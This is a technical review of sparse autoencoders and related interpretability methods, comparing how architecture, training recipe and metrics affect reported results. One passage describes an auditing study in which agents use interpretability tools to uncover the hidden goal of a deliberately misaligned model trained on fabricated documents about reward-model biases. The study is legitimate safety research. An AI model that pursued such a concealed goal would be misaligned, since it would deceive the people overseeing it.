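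The suites also exclude different inputs. According to Delisle and Tan, the Gemma and Llama suites exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, while Qwen-Scope filters out activation vectors with unusually large norms, at an unstated cutoff. Massive activations can distort an SAE, so the choice of filter may affect the dictionary.

Some SAEs also change after training. He et al. trained the Llama Scope SAEs with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) and *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) both use the Llama Scope SAE with 131,072 latents at layer 15. The first describes it as a TopK SAE and reports decoder directions with lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. The second loads it as a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.33 and rescales every decoder direction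 to length one, adjusting the encoder to compensate. Both forms can give the same reconstruction. But if a researcher steers the model by adding a fixed multiple of a decoder direction, the size of the added vector can differ between latents by a factor of about 2.5 in the first form, while it is the same for every latent in the second.

An SAE's L0 after conversion may differ from its nominal value. Delisle and Tan measured L0s between 29 and 35 for six Llama Scope SAEs, well below the 50 used in training, although part of the drop could come from their choice of text.

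### Latents for a single word

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared releases by deleting latents and observing the effect on the language model. They studied single-token latents, which respond to one word and its close variants, such as "triangle", "Triangle" and "triangular". Each of these latents stands for a known word, so researchers can pair latents from different SAEs by word. The study covers 3.9 million latents in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama.

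One of their two detectors looks at the 20 tokens that activate a latent most strongly. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, the latent needs a gap ratio of at least 0.3:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

For example, activations of 10 and 6 give a gap ratio of 0.4. One word and its variants must also fill at least 60% of the 20 places, and the top token must be a complete word. By this test, single-token latents were 46 times as common in Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B as in Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B.

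Cho and colleagues attribute Llama Scope's near-absence of such latents to the conversion to JumpReLU, which changes the distribution of activations. So for their deletion experiments, they used a detector that compares each decoder direction with the model's input token embeddings and doesn't use activations. The closest embedding must have a cosine similarity above 0.2, and the gap ratio between the two highest similarities must be in the top 1% for that layer. This detector selects about 0.55% of the Gemma Scope latents and 0.27% of the Llama Scope latents, which reduces the 46-fold gap to a twofold one. The twofold figure isn't reliable either, because the detector can select at most 1% of the latents in a layer, which compresses large differences. But most of the original gap clearly depended on the detection method.

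### Necessity, anchoring and recovery

To delete latent $i$, Cho and colleagues subtract its contribution from the model's activation wherever the latent is on, and run the rest of the model as usual:

$$x' = x - f_i\, d_i$$

They did this on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and measured the results in three ways. **Necessity** is how much the logit of the latent's word falls. The logit is the model's raw score for that word as the next token. A layer passes if its single-token latents lower this logit significantly more than randomly chosen latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

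A layer counts as **anchoring** if deletions in it significantly change the logit-lens reading at one or more later layers. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which words the model ranks highest there. **Recovery** is the share of latents whose word keeps a logit-lens rank no worse than twice its old one, with some allowance for words near the top. A word that starts in 20th place can fall to 35th and still count as recovered, but not to 50th.

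| Language model | SAEs | Layers showing necessity | Layers that anchor | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Community BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google's JumpReLU SAEs | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Community BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
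| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

The necessity test gave the most consistent result, with 178 of 208 layers passing. The effect grew with depth, while deletions in early layers caused more disruption downstream. On Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the logit fell by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter.

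Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope latents are locally redundant, meaning that other latents can take their place. Their abstract presents this as a difference between SAE families on the same base model. But they use Llama Scope only on the two Llama-based models, and they use no other SAEs on those models. The comparison therefore changes both the language model and the SAE, so the redundancy could be a property of Llama.

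The logits don't fit the idea of redundancy well either. On Llama 3.1 8B, deleting a Llama Scope latent lowered its word's logit by a median of 0.374, compared with 0.002 to 0.027 in the Gemma rows. On the DeepSeek model, under the same family label, the median was 0.003, about 1/120 of the Llama 3.1 8B median.

"Recovery" is also a slightly misleading name, because the researchers measure it at the layer where they make the deletion, before later layers can respond. High recovery might mean that other latents represent the same word, or that the word remains in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which the deletion leaves in place. This part is large for Llama Scope, where Delisle and Tan found that six of its SAEs left 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained.

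Cho and colleagues note that the Gemma 3 row with 90.8% recovery is an exception. They label those SAEs "GemmaScope", but the original suite covers only Gemma 2, so the SAEs must come from Gemma Scope 2. That suite added a frequency penalty and a Matryoshka loss, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The exception could therefore come from the new training recipe, the different language model or both.

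### Two comparisons with opposite results

The stronger evidence comes from two comparisons of SAEs trained on the same language model. In the larger one, Cho and colleagues found words for which both the community BatchTopK SAE and Google's SAE had a single-token latent at the same layer. In the smaller one, they compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from a single developer, with the same width, layer and treatment of the decoder.

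| | BatchTopK against Google's JumpReLU | TopK against JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Layers | Up to 25 per model | Layer 1 only |
| Width | 32,768 against 16,384 | 18,432 for both |
| Matched pairs | 627 | 142 |
| Average fall in the word's rank | 278 against 196 places (p = 0.004) | 200 against 311 places (p = 0.036) |
| Disruption of later layers | 15,537 against 8,554 (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸) | Not reported |

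BatchTopK latents mattered more than JumpReLU latents in the first comparison, but TopK latents mattered less than JumpReLU latents in the second. Cho and colleagues infer that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between families. In their discussion, they leave training data, width and recipe as possible explanations, but in their abstract they name only the recipe.

The p-value for the larger comparison overstates the evidence, because the same word often appears at several layers. On Gemma 2 2B, the 474 pairs cover only 157 distinct tokens, and "operatorname", a command from mathematical typesetting, appears at 13 layers. BatchTopK had the stronger anchoring in 80% of pairs for function words and 61% for content words. Recovery, the measure behind the claim about Llama Scope, did not differ significantly between the two sets of SAEs.

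### Is the recipe the only candidate left?

This argument by elimination works only if both comparisons test the activation function, and the larger one probably doesn't. Its community SAEs match those in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* in language model, width and number of layers. If they are the same SAEs, they were trained with a Matryoshka loss on 750 million tokens from the Pile, while the Gemma Scope SAEs of this width were trained on 4 billion tokens of Google's own data. The L0s probably differed too. The community SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have an L0 of 40, while Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* recommends the SAEs with an L0 closest to 100 as defaults.

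Both sides may have used the same activation function during the deletions. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs, lists one of the community Matryoshka SAEs as JumpReLU, and Cho and colleagues label the BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 as converted to JumpReLU. If so, the larger comparison is between two JumpReLU SAEs with different widths, L0s and training.

The smaller comparison does change the activation function, but its SAEs may differ in L0. Cho and colleagues report an L0 of 25 for the TopK SAE and none for the JumpReLU SAE, although they had JumpReLU SAEs with L0s of 14, 26 and 95. A separate experiment at several sparsity levels suggests that the unreported L0 matters less than the choice of measure. The table gives the average change in the word's logit after deleting a latent, so a more negative number means a more important latent.

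| L0 | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | – | −0.041 |
| 25 (TopK) or 26 (JumpReLU) | −0.152 | −0.039 |
| 50 | −0.094 | – |
| 75 | −0.060 | – |
| 100 (TopK) or 95 (JumpReLU) | −0.036 | −0.043 |

Deleting a latent from the TopK SAE with an L0 of 25 lowers the logit at least 3.5 times as much as deleting one from any of the JumpReLU SAEs. Deleting a JumpReLU latent has a slightly larger effect only when the TopK SAE has an L0 of 100. Measured by logits, the smaller comparison would probably agree with the larger one rather than reverse it.

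These averages aren't restricted to matched words, and they use logits where the 142-pair test uses ranks. The two measures can disagree. Many low-ranked words have similar scores, so a tiny change in logit may drop one of them hundreds of places, while the top word's logit can fall a lot without changing its rank. The choice of measure is therefore a simpler explanation for the reversal than an unidentified part of the recipe, and Cho and colleagues don't rule it out.

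Even a real reversal wouldn't rule out the activation function as a cause. The activation function could have opposite effects at different layers, and the smaller comparison covers only layer 1 and tests TopK, not BatchTopK. It could also interact with the training recipe, helping under one recipe and hurting under another. Ruling out causes one at a time works only if the list of candidates is complete and each can be ruled out independently of the others.

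Cho and colleagues have more direct evidence that something besides the activation function matters. They compared the community JumpReLU SAEs with Gemma Scope at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, so the language model, layer and activation function were the same. The median damage was 0.51 log2 units for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for the community SAEs (p = 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵). If these units describe changes in rank, a typical deletion multiplied the word's rank by about 1.4 in Gemma Scope and 4.2 in the community SAEs. This supports their advice to repeat deletion tests whenever a project switches SAE families.

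This comparison doesn't identify the cause of the difference. Cho and colleagues suggest that Gemma Scope's unit-length decoder directions keep each deletion small. But a deletion removes the activation times the decoder direction, and Gemma Scope's separate encoder can compensate for a shorter direction with a larger activation. The community SAEs have tied weights, which presumably means that the encoder reuses the decoder's weights. The two sets of SAEs therefore differ in architecture as well as training recipe, and their widths also differ slightly.

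### Eight architectures at a middle layer

Cho and colleagues also counted single-token latents in SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, mostly from the SAEBench collection. The shares at a width of about 16,000 were:

| SAE | Single-token latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 150 | 0.92% |
| BatchTopK | 156 | 0.95% |
| JumpReLU (SAEBench) | 157 | 0.96% |
| JumpReLU (Gemma Scope) | 158 | 0.96% |
| ReLU | 162 | 0.99% |
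| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 162 | 0.99% |
| p-annealing | 68 | 0.42% |
| Gated | 63 | 0.38% |

They conclude that the activation function hardly affects how common single-token latents are at middle layers. However, their count uses a detector that can select at most 1% of a layer's latents, or about 164 here. Six of the eight SAEs are close to that ceiling, so their counts would be similar even if one had far more single-token latents than another.

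The two low counts are more informative because the ceiling can't explain them. If the p-annealing SAE is the ReLU version, it has the same architecture as the ordinary ReLU SAE but a different penalty, and it has fewer than half as many single-token latents. That would point to the training recipe more directly than the elimination argument does, provided the two SAEs have similar L0s, which Cho and colleagues don't report. For most of these SAEs, they counted the latents but didn't delete them. Deleting them would have allowed a comparison of several activation functions on one model and layer, with far fewer training differences than there are between Gemma Scope and the community SAEs.

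## The same problem in other interpretability methods

Researchers also often compare other interpretability methods without separating the architecture from the training recipe. In some cases, a training choice changes both which method scores better and what researchers conclude about the model under study.

### Crosscoders and concepts that seem new

A crosscoder is related to the SAE and compares two models, usually a base language model and the chat model trained from it. It reads both models' activations on the same text. Each latent $j$ has one activation $f_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, which help reconstruct the base and chat activations respectively. If the base direction has almost no length, the latent contributes only to the chat reconstruction. Earlier work took such "chat-only" latents to be concepts that chat training had introduced.

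Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of them to the L1 loss instead. They call a latent chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. The penalty in an L1 crosscoder is

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2\right)$$

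and it can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

**Complete shrinkage** is an extreme form of the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in ordinary SAEs. Suppose a concept has a strength of 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With squared error and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty lowers each strength by 0.5, stopping at zero, so 3 becomes 2.5 and 0.4 becomes 0. The concept then seems new in the chat model, although the base model has a weak version of it.

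**Latent decoupling** happens when the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. If one shared latent has an activation of 2 and two directions of length 1, its penalty is $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$, leaving out $\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activation of 2 and one direction of length 1, give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, so the L1 loss is the same for both solutions. If the models use the concept in partly different contexts, splitting even saves a latent, because the correct solution needs three (one for the common contexts and one for each model's own) and the split solution needs only two. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours the shared latent wherever both models use the concept.

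To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues use a test called latent scaling. They take a latent's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ is the base model's activation on input $x_i$. They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, a ratio of 0.6 could mean that the chat model has the concept every time the latent fires and the base model has it 60% of the time. To tell the two errors apart, they repeat the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. A high ratio in the unreconstructed part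 indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They then repeated the comparison on four other model pairs. In the table, a chat-only label (or its equivalent for other kinds of further training) is false if the latent's ratio is above 0.6.

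| Further training of | L1: labelled as new | L1: false labels | BatchTopK: labelled as new | BatchTopK: false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, for chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, for chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, for chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| A 1.5B Qwen model, for reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, for medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |

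Someone with only the L1 crosscoder could have concluded that chat training gave Gemma thousands of new concepts. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, they would have estimated a little over a hundred, though that number depends on the cutoff. In the last two rows, BatchTopK made no false labels only because it didn't label any latents. To keep the numbers equal, Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the largest length differences. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents passed the scaling test, so the L1 crosscoder found fewer latents that were actually new, even though it labelled far more as new.

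The two crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. With either crosscoder, adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap between these predictions on the first nine tokens of a reply. They then split the 3,176 latents in half by length difference. With BatchTopK, the half that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the first half did no better than the second. When they ranked the L1 latents by the scaling test instead, the result nearly matched BatchTopK's.

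The two crosscoders differed in more than their sparsity rule. The BatchTopK crosscoder had an auxiliary loss for dead latents, which the L1 crosscoder lacked. The BatchTopK weights started at a length of 1.0, compared with 0.05 for L1, and Minder and colleagues found this setting crucial for convergence. The L1 loss is still the most likely cause, because the false latents show the two errors that the loss should produce. A variation within the BatchTopK recipe also supports this. When Minder and colleagues selected the active latents separately for each model, which removes the advantage of sharing, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling.

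Later papers have adopted BatchTopK. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites shrinkage and decoupling as the reason. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with a set of latents reserved for shared concepts, so any improvement over a plain L1 crosscoder could come from either change.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, kept BatchTopK fixed while changing the architecture. Their crosscoder reserves some latents for each model and sets the other model's decoder direction to zero for those latents. They tested it on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. They also converted an older design with reserved shared latents from L1 to BatchTopK, so that the sparsity rule could not explain the result. The new architecture recovered more of the exclusive concepts, usually with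 more false positives. But researchers choose its number of exclusive latents. In one comparison of Llama and Qwen they reserved 5%, so that number is not evidence of how much the two models differ.

### End-to-end SAEs and a short fine-tune

An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. During training, its reconstruction replaces the real activation, and the loss includes the KL divergence, which measures how much this replacement changes the model's predictions. End-to-end training gives a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity but takes much more compute, because every step has to run the language model and pass gradients back through part of it.

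Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested how much of this gain requires the full procedure. He trained SAEs on squared error alone and switched to a combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

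The factor $\alpha$ is recomputed for each batch. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 200 and the loss is still 2. Without this rescaling, the sparsity penalty in ReLU SAEs would become too strong or too weak when the loss changed.

The fine-tune removed between 20% and 50% of the extra prediction loss that an SAE causes, and Karvonen reports significant reductions for both ReLU and TopK. He compared it with full end-to-end training on TopK SAEs, using the same data in the same order. On Gemma 2 2B, at a width of about 65,000, the results depended on $k$:

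| Active latents (k) | Short fine-tune compared with full end-to-end training |
|---|---|
| 20 | Worse, and not fully converged |
| 40 | As good or better |
| 80 | As good or better |
| 160 | As good or better; squared error alone also about matched end-to-end training |

So at most sparsity levels, researchers who compare a fully end-to-end SAE with an ordinary one attribute a gain to end-to-end training as a whole, when using it for only the last few percent of training could produce the same gain. The result at $k = 20$ is less clear, because very sparse SAEs may need end-to-end training from the start, or the fine-tune may only have needed more tokens or a different learning rate.

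Karvonen also tried other ways to correct the same error, such as small trainable adapters in the language model or after the SAE. Each worked by itself but helped little when added to a fine-tuned SAE. Suppose an SAE raises the model's loss by 0.20, fine-tuning reduces this increase to 0.12, and an adapter alone reduces it to 0.15. If the two methods corrected independent faults, together they should reduce it to about 0.09. A result near 0.12 would mean that they correct mostly the same fault, and Karvonen's results look like this. Readers therefore can't add up the gains that separate papers report for these methods over an untouched SAE.

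The lower loss did not bring better results on every measure. On SAEBench, fine-tuning substantially improved ReLU SAEs' scores on sparse probing and on a test of whether researchers can change one attribute of a subject without changing others, but it lowered scores on a test of removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

### Transcoders and the skip connection

A transcoder predicts the output of a model component, usually an MLP layer, from the component's *input*. Its latents are meant to describe what the layer does, while an SAE's latents describe what one set of activations contains. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

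$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared all three under largely the same recipe. Every network used TopK with the same $k$ and number of latents, and was trained on 8 billion tokens with the same optimiser and batch size to minimise the squared error on the MLP's output, with no auxiliary loss. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$. The detection test is the usual automated interpretability test on whole passages. In the fuzzing test, a language model reads a latent's description and judges whether highlighted words are the ones that activate it.

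| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | MLP output | MLP input | MLP input |
| Linear path | No | No | Yes |
| Fuzzing accuracy | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Increase in the model's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The skip transcoder beats the SAE on every measure, but the middle column shows that its advantages in interpretability and loss have different sources. Moving from the SAE to the plain transcoder accounts for most of the gain in interpretability but slightly worsens the model's loss. Adding the linear path then lowers the loss by 0.50 points and improves interpretability only a little. The pattern is similar with 64 active latents.

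On Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, Paulo and colleagues compare skip transcoders only with SAEs, so the gain can't be split in this way. On Gemma, the fuzzing score was 80.5% for the SAE and 84.6% for the skip transcoder, and the increase in loss was 1.60% and 0.53% respectively.

Adding a linear path to the SAE would not complete the experiment, because an SAE's input is also its target and an unrestricted path could copy it without using the latents. A more useful control would be an SAE trained on the MLP's *input*, because the transcoder's latents read different activations from the original SAE's, and the ones the transcoder reads may be easier to describe. If the new SAE scored as well as the transcoder, the advantage would come from which activations the latents read, not from what they learn to predict.

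The linear path also makes comparisons at equal $k$ less fair. It adds only about 1% more weights on Pythia-160M, but it is active on every token and doesn't count towards $k$. Part of the skip transcoder's fidelity therefore comes from a component that no latent explains. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the path with a linear approximation of the MLP, which would show how much the latents add.

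The skip transcoders' latents do not do better than the SAEs' on every test. On sparse probing, the SAEs scored between 0.9 and 4 points higher at three layers of Gemma 2 2B, but the skip transcoders scored higher at most layers of Pythia-160M.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the latents with ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is accurate. The NLAs evaluated in the paper explain 60% to 80% of the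 variance in the activations.

Nothing in the reward requires the text to be readable or true. What the NLA writes therefore depends heavily on the other parts of the recipe:

| Part | What Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested |
|---|---|
| Both networks start as copies of the target model | No comparison with another starting model |
| "Warm start": both first train on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5 | Informal; some early runs without it produced garbled text while variance explained rose |
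| Reinforcement learning | Repeated evaluations during training; most scores improved |
| Logarithm in the reward | Informal; removing it slowed training but gave better writing at equal variance explained |
| Penalty for drifting from the verbalizer's earlier behaviour | No ablation reported |
| About 95% ordinary text and 5% chat transcripts | No ablation reported |

A later forum post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested the warm start more strictly. It trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed only the summaries. Claude wrote its usual summaries in one run and false ones in another, such as a claim that a text about Latin American textiles traces the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model then judged how much of each NLA's output was true of the text.

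| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 70% | 68% |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs explain almost the same share of variance, the measure they were trained on, but one makes about eleven times as many true claims. The runs differed only in the warm-start text, so this is a component effect in the strict sense. Variance explained therefore can't show whether an NLA's claims are true. A likely explanation is that both NLAs usually quote the last word of the text correctly, which may carry much of the information used for reconstruction. An NLA warm-started on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, still explained 67% of the variance.

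Reinforcement learning did remove some useless content. A sentence about destroying Carthage, appended to every summary, disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 steps. The low rates of true claims may be specific to a small model and a small data set. In Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about a text's general theme were true, although that NLA explained less of the variance (61%).

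The comparison of NLAs with SAEs has a different confound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the hidden goal of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included made-up documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The NLA and the SAE read the same layer and were trained on generic data without those documents. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause even without access to the model's training data, but the SAE did not reliably help.

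The two methods had equal data but different starting weights. The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already learned from the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point this out and interpret the result as bringing out knowledge that the model already had. Someone auditing a real model could use the same starting point, so the comparison is a fair test of the two packages, but it doesn't show that text is a better format than latents. Starting the NLA from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the effect of the format from that of the starting weights. This may be feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report informally that their NLAs transfer well between versions of a model.

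Another baseline, PastLens, was closer to the NLA. It trains a language model to reproduce the words that came before an activation, without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave NLAs and PastLens models the same further training in answering questions about activations. PastLens was often competitive and took less compute, although with a lot of training it sometimes ignored the question. An NLA taken straight from the warm start sometimes beat one that had gone through reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit for answering questions may therefore come from any early practice at turning activations into text.

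### Were neurons readable all along?

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers were wrong about the cause of this difficulty. His main example is InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier used in much early interpretability work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which researchers usually attributed to superposition.

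Cammarata blames faults in the architecture instead. Later networks include changes that help deep layers learn. When he made such changes to InceptionV1, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

Two further experiments go beyond comparing an old network with a new one. In one, Cammarata retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers were still messy. So neither better tools for viewing neurons nor a quirk of the original training run can explain the whole difference. If he used the same training settings for both architectures, the experiment also rules out a better training recipe as the explanation.

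He also trained improved networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated features, the small networks should have been much harder to read. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has several for different kinds of car.

This is good evidence that the architecture, rather than a lack of neurons, made InceptionV1's late neurons hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about which fault was responsible, because the original and improved networks differ in several ways. The 99% figure also depends on what a rater accepts as a single concept, a difficulty Cammarata raises when discussing language models.

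Readable neurons don't rule out superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post that predates the essay, points out that neurons can respond to several things for reasons other than superposition. That supports Cammarata's view that such neurons were poor evidence for superposition. But it also means that making neurons readable doesn't directly test whether a network stores other features as directions spread across many neurons.

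There is some evidence that InceptionV1 has features that aren't apparent from single neurons. Elhage and colleagues used its early layers as an example of neurons that clearly match features, such as curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied SAEs to those layers and found additional curve detectors that examining single neurons had missed. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. These results come from early layers of the original architecture, so they don't contradict Cammarata's result for the last layer of the improved networks. Training SAEs on the improved networks would test whether they also have features that aren't apparent from their neurons, even though those neurons are readable.

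### From InceptionV1 to language models

Cammarata extends his argument to language models, but without an equivalent of the retrained InceptionV1. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The language model, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron all changed between the two estimates, so they don't show that neurons in newer models are more interpretable.

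Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more direct measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP blocks on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They conclude that a few strongly active neurons account for most of what these blocks contribute, though they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

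inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 models, keeping the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased. Both figures are well above the 7.8% for Goodfire's model. Meanwhile, the *number* of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore look cleaner by the share of neurons and harder to read by the number, which matters more to someone who has to interpret each one.

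Other evidence partly supports Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This result doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. They also studied existing trained language models, so their result can't show whether a change in architecture made the neurons readable.

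## Random variation and the choice of metric

A comparison between two SAEs can mislead even if they match in recipe, L0 and width. Retraining the same SAE from another random seed changes its score, so a small gap may be due to chance. And a real gap is useful only if the score measures something researchers want from an SAE.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to measure more than the curve of error against L0. It has eight tests:

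| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text with the SAE's reconstruction in place |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How often a latent for a general concept stays off because a more specific latent has taken over |
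| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can move Paris to Japan, say, while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

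These tests covered more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds: ReLU, p-annealing, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The SAEs were trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0s from 20 to 1,000. All of them were trained with one open-source library on the same amount of text, so the wider ones used more compute. They are much more closely matched than SAEs from different releases. But the seven kinds still differ in their losses as well as their activation functions, so the rankings compare combinations of the two.

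The ranking depends heavily on the test. On Gemma, at a width of 65,000 and L0s below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka, though fifth on loss recovered, did best on five of the eight tests at typical L0s. Gated SAEs beat p-annealing on loss recovered but did worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs came last on loss recovered but had the best single-latent probing scores at L0s above 200.

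Results also depend on SAE width and the language model. Wider SAEs generally recovered more loss and had more interpretable latents, but most kinds scored worse on absorption and SCR as width increased. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts only weakly.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since an SAE can be good for one purpose and bad for another. But some of it could come from noisy tests or tests that measure the wrong thing.

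### How noisy are the scores?

In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin scored one unchanged Gemma Scope SAE five times on each test, varying only the random seed of the evaluation. Any spread in the scores is noise from the test itself. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the gap between two SAEs that are each scored once is reliable (at the usual 95% level) only if it exceeds

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s$$

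The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor $t_{0.025,\,4}$ is about 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

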